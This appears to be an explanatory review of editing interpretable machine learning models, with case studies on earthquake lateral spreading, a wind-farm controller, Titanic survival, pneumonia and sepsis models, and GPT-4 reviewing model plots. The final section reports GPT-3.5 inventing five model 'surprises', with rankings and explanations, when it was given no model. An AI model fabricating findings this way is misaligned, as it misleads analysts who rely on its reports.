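Earthquake shaking can make wet, loose soil behave like a liquid, and the ground may then slide sideways, often towards a river. Engineers call this lateral spreading. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) fitted an EBM to 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. The ground had moved sideways by at least 0.3 metres at 42% of the sites. The model used five features (groundwater depth, strength of shaking, elevation, slope and distance to the nearest river) and included all ten pairs of them.

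Soil mechanics predicts more spreading where groundwater is shallow and shaking is strong. Hsiao and colleagues found two clear conflicts between this expectation and the plots, then counted the training sites each conflict was based on.

| Part of the plot | Model's score | Training sites | Sites that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve: groundwater shallower than 0.7 m | Negative | 21 | 2 |
| Surface: groundwater shallower than 1.2 m, shaking above 0.51 g | −0.7 | 35 | 2 |

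They suspect that these places had a different kind of soil, which the data do not record. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the 35 sites were independent and each had a 42% chance of spreading, two or fewer would spread only about twice in a million tries. But neighbouring sites share the same ground, so the 35 may amount to only a few independent cases. The model had probably learned a pattern that holds in parts of Christchurch but would not hold elsewhere.

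Soil mechanics predicts the joint effect, and a pure interaction surface can be negative exactly where the joint effect is highest, as it is for the OR function. The negative value on the surface is therefore not enough to show a conflict. The Christchurch result does conflict with the prediction because the main effect of shaking is also strongly negative above 0.51 g.

Hsiao and colleagues changed the model after training, in four steps:

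1. For groundwater and shaking, they picked out the parts of each curve that they trusted and fitted an S-shaped curve to them, which can only rise or only fall.
2. For distance to the river, they drew a single step, because a river bank gives the ground somewhere to slide only if it is close.
3. For each pair of these three features, they added the two new curves together to make a new surface and rescaled it to the old surface's lowest and highest values.
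4. They replaced a cell of the old surface only if the two versions differed by more than 40% of the old surface's range.

This replaced about 12% of the 900 cells on the surface for groundwater and shaking. An alternative rule, based on the percentage change in each cell, mostly altered cells near zero and did not fix the problem.

The third step has a weakness. A sum of two curves contains no interaction, so the replaced cells repeat main effects that the model already counts elsewhere. This may partly explain why the surface for shaking and distance to the river became the most important term after the edit, with its average contribution rising from 0.52 to 0.81. Because the edit caused that rise, it isn't new evidence about earthquakes.

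The edits made the model less accurate on held-out sites.

| | Original EBM | Edited EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The edited model corrected 56 of the original model's errors but made 109 new ones, mostly false alarms. One false alarm was at a site 90 metres from the river, where shaking was strong but the ground did not spread. The edit raised the site's score for shaking and distance from −3.7 to +3.2, which multiplied the predicted odds of spreading by about 1,000. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model's correct prediction here rested on a physically wrong relationship. They consider the edited model's logic sound and attribute its error to a lack of soil data.

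That argument would be stronger with a test on another earthquake. The held-out sites are also in Christchurch and share its unrecorded soil conditions, so they favour the original model. An engineer who wants predictions for a different city might still do better with the edited one. Part of the loss may also be avoidable, since Hsiao and colleagues did not refit the remaining terms, which had been fitted alongside the old curves. They also did not edit the original model's most influential term, the surface for elevation and shaking, because they had no clear physical expectation for elevation.

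### A wind farm's controller

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* goes further and requires a term to be justifiable, meaning that a market expert could explain it to the grid operator. The study simulates the control of Norther, a 370-megawatt wind farm off the Belgian coast. Every minute, a controller chooses how far the farm's output should depart from its trading schedule. The farm earns money if the departure helps balance the grid and pays if it makes the imbalance worse. A neural network first learned to make these choices by trial and error, and an EBM with five curves and ten surfaces then learned to imitate it.

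One of the curves raised output when the wind farm had already delivered more than scheduled in the current 15-minute period, and lowered it when the farm had delivered less. An expert could justify this while the farm is deliberately holding back power, because the adjustment continues a chosen strategy. But the farm can also deliver too much or too little because the wind forecast was wrong. The curve would then move output further in the direction of the forecast error, regardless of what the grid needed.

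The researchers replaced the curve with a surface for the energy delivered so far and the estimated forecast error, so that the controller responds to past deliveries only when the farm is holding back power. A single curve cannot represent that condition, so the pair term made this model easier to justify. Their expert version has one curve, for the price, and six surfaces. The table shows what the farm would have paid per megawatt of capacity in each 15-minute period.

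| Controller | Cost (euros) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | – |
| Simple price threshold | 1.47 | 54% |
| Full EBM | 0.36 | 89% |
| Expert EBM | 0.63 | 80% |
| Expert EBM, trained with more weight on high-value actions | 0.58 | 82% |
| Neural network | 0.21 | 93% |

The expert version loses some of the savings but still does much better than the price threshold, a common method in the industry. Deleting a curve carries a risk, because an interaction surface can absorb a main effect that is missing from the model. Two of the six surfaces include the energy delivered so far, so the deleted curve could reappear in them. Purifying the surfaces would show whether it had.

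The researchers also kept an effect they had not expected. They thought the controller should cut output more as the price became more negative, but it cut output most sharply when the latest price estimate was between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour, and less at prices just below that range. They checked the data and found that the final price was more likely to stay negative when the estimate was in this range. They tentatively suggest that other companies' controllers react only at even lower prices, which reduces the risk that everyone reacts at once and overshoots. Hsiao and colleagues also checked their data, but found a pattern that they had physical reasons not to trust.

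A surface in the wind-farm model also matched a known fact. The effect of the forecast grid imbalance was clearly different in the second minute of each period. The grid operator publishes prices with a two-minute delay, so the second minute is the last in which the latest price still describes the previous period. It makes sense for a controller to rely more on the forecast then. The researchers found this explanation after seeing the heatmap, but it is more convincing than a general story because the delay is a documented rule that fits one specific row. All of these results come from simulations with historical data, and no real wind farm has used the controller.

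### The Titanic

Koike checks BAM, the model whose surfaces are single hills or valleys, against the history of the Titanic. A version with three surfaces predicts which passengers survived:

- **Sex and class:** a hill at women in first class.
- **Age and class:** a valley at older adults in third class.
- **Sex and number of siblings or spouses aboard:** a hill at women with none.

For one passenger, who died, the surfaces contribute +0.005, −2.012 and +0.097. Adding the constant of −0.010 gives a total of about −1.92, which corresponds to a predicted survival chance of 13%.

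Koike finds the first two surfaces consistent with history, reasoning that the crew probably gave priority to women in first class and that few adults in the lower class survived. But Koike knew this before looking at the plots and cites no historical source for it. The model was also fitted to the passengers' survival records, so the match shows only that it reproduced its data, as with San Francisco on the map of Californian prices.

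The third surface would make a better test, because fewer people have an expectation about it. Koike calls it an adjustment for single women and does not compare it with history. The label goes beyond the data, since a woman with no sibling or spouse aboard may have been married or travelling with her children. The hill could mean that women with no siblings or spouses aboard had an advantage, or that women in large families had a disadvantage. Moving a constant between the hill and the general effect of being a woman switches between these two descriptions without changing any prediction. A historian could say beforehand which groups of women should differ, and an analyst could then compare those groups' survival rates.

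### Monotonicity constraints

Analysts can also prevent an implausible shape during training. A monotonicity constraint forces the prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases. Watanabe and colleagues do this in their model, CGA2M+, by penalizing tree splits that go the wrong way. On the Californian data, constraints on three features lowered the test error from 50,489 to 48,258 dollars, while the training error rose from 31,264 to 39,179. One would expect both changes if the constraints mainly stopped the model from fitting noise. On data from a customer survey about cafés, constraining 31 of 37 features lowered the test error from 1.167 to 1.141.

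A lower test error does not show that every constraint is right. One of the three Californian constraints concerns the age of the houses, and its correct direction is not obvious. Buyers may pay less for an old house, but old districts may be more central. A constraint can also remove an unexpected effect before anyone sees it, as would have happened in the wind-farm case if the researchers had required the controller to cut output more at every lower price.

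Even when the joint effect of two features is monotonic, their interaction surface may not be. Suppose that prices rise with income in both old and new districts, but faster in new ones. If the features are independent, the purified surface must average zero over the two kinds of district at every income, so if it rises with income in new districts, it must fall in old ones. Constraining each surface to rise, as CGA2M+ allows, therefore either rules out the interaction or forces part of the main effect into the surface. It is better to constrain the joint effect or the whole prediction, and to expect the purified surface to fall in places.

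A constraint on one term can also move the unwanted pattern into another. Caruana warned in the 2017 talk that forcing a main effect to be smooth will move the jagged detail into the interaction surfaces during training, unless those surfaces have a matching constraint. In the pneumonia model, smoothing the age curve happened to remove the implausible drop in risk after age 100, but this only appeared to solve the problem.

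### Editing by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets experts redraw a model's terms with a mouse. The program shows how each edit changes accuracy and which patient groups the edit affects, and it keeps a dated list of edits where users can note their reasons. Two physicians on the team used it to revise a pneumonia model and a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

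In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100. Wang and colleagues raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of 5,000 patients, turned two correct predictions into false alarms and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. This change is too small to show whether the edit was right. Wang and colleagues mention that people who live past 100 may really be unusually resilient. They made the edit anyway because wrongly denying care to a very old patient seemed worse than treating one unnecessarily. They made similar choices in the sepsis model, smoothing out dips in risk at high temperatures and raising the risk for very low blood pressure.

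Whether a model's values need these edits depends on how the model will be used. Caruana pointed out that the original pneumonia model would suit a health insurer, which needs to know how patients fare with the care they actually receive.

Experts also disagree about what to edit. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model of loan repayment, in which applicants with almost no debt scored slightly worse than those with a little more. Five found this plausible, because people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five still removed the effect, one because other features would account for inexperience and the other to avoid punishing people without debt. A third kept it, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant worried that anybody could use the program to add whatever relationship they liked.

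The physicians edited only single-feature curves, although both models had ten interaction surfaces. A flat age curve above 100 does not make the prediction flat there if a surface for age and another feature still changes with age. The program can edit surfaces too, but it would be safer to check the predictions by raising a patient's age step by step and watching the total risk.

### Removing a feature, a pair or a value

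The result of deleting a problematic term depends on whether the analyst then retrains the model. Suppose that asthma lowers the log-odds of death by 0.4, that 10% of patients have asthma, and that wheezing affects 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. If the analyst removes the asthma column and retrains, wheezing partly replaces it and lowers the log-odds by about 0.18. The dangerous effect now also applies to wheezing patients without asthma, and it no longer appears in a plot labeled "asthma".

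For this reason, Caruana advises keeping the suspect feature, letting the model learn as much of the bias as possible from that feature, and only then deleting or editing its term. This works best when one term holds the whole effect. It can fail for the cancer drugs in the readmission model. If six drugs all indicate that a patient is having chemotherapy, setting the term for one drug to zero leaves most of the effect in the other five.

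An analyst should purify a surface before deleting it, because the deletion may otherwise remove part of a main effect. If the analyst then retrains the model, a correlated pair may replace the deleted one, as the surrogate pairs did in the simulations. Comparing the joint effects before and after retraining would reveal such a replacement better than checking that the deleted pair has disappeared from the list.

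### Language models that look for surprises

A model with hundreds of terms has too many plots for experts to read, so some researchers have asked language models to read them first. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) converted each curve of a pneumonia model into a list of intervals and values. They gave the lists one at a time to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to report anything that contradicted medical knowledge.

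GPT-4 listed six features with surprising curves. Some of the entries were useful, such as a fall in risk at extremely high heart rates, which it attributed to possible confounding or a lack of data. Others were doubtful, such as the one that flagged a fall in risk as blood pressure rose. Doctors worry about low blood pressure in a serious infection, as the physicians who edited the sepsis model did. The list omitted asthma, although the data came from the same pneumonia records.

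The clearest mistake is treating a single term as a full prediction. Asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 read the correct value from the age curve, 0.29, and converted it to a 57.2% probability of death. Lengerich and colleagues call this answer correct, but 0.29 is only what age adds to the log-odds. About 10.9% of the patients died, which corresponds to a constant of roughly −2.1, so the risk is about 14%. This error is even easier to make with an interaction surface, which also leaves out two main effects.

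When Lengerich and colleagues asked the older GPT-3.5 for surprises without giving it any model, it invented five, with rankings and explanations. GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to interpret. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did well on simple graph tasks, such as finding the largest jump in each of 31 graphs, and demonstrates how it can detect anomalies. Today's language models are far more capable, so these errors are little evidence of how often a current one would go wrong.

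The 2023 experiment doesn't measure how many real problems GPT-4 found or missed, and it used only single-feature curves. To test surfaces, researchers would plant known errors in some and leave others intact, then count the errors found and the false alarms. They would also need to include a real but unexpected effect, like the wind farm's response to prices. A language model that has learned what experts expect will tend to flag such an effect, and an analyst who edits every flagged term would delete it.

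### Checks in models that make real decisions

None of these cases documents an expert checking an interaction surface in a model already in use. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance there, but their paper predates that step. The closest accounts come from the data scientists they interviewed, four of whom worked in finance. Two said they had to remove counterintuitive patterns because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants, who can't make sense of an explanation based on a strange curve. At one company, a legal compliance team inspected the model's behaviour and decided which features it could use.

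A third had built a system that automatically smoothed curves and enforced monotonicity, and said this had made predictions more accurate after deployment. This is the most relevant kind of evidence because it concerns how edited models performed in use. But it is one person's recollection, given without figures, and it does not cover interaction surfaces.
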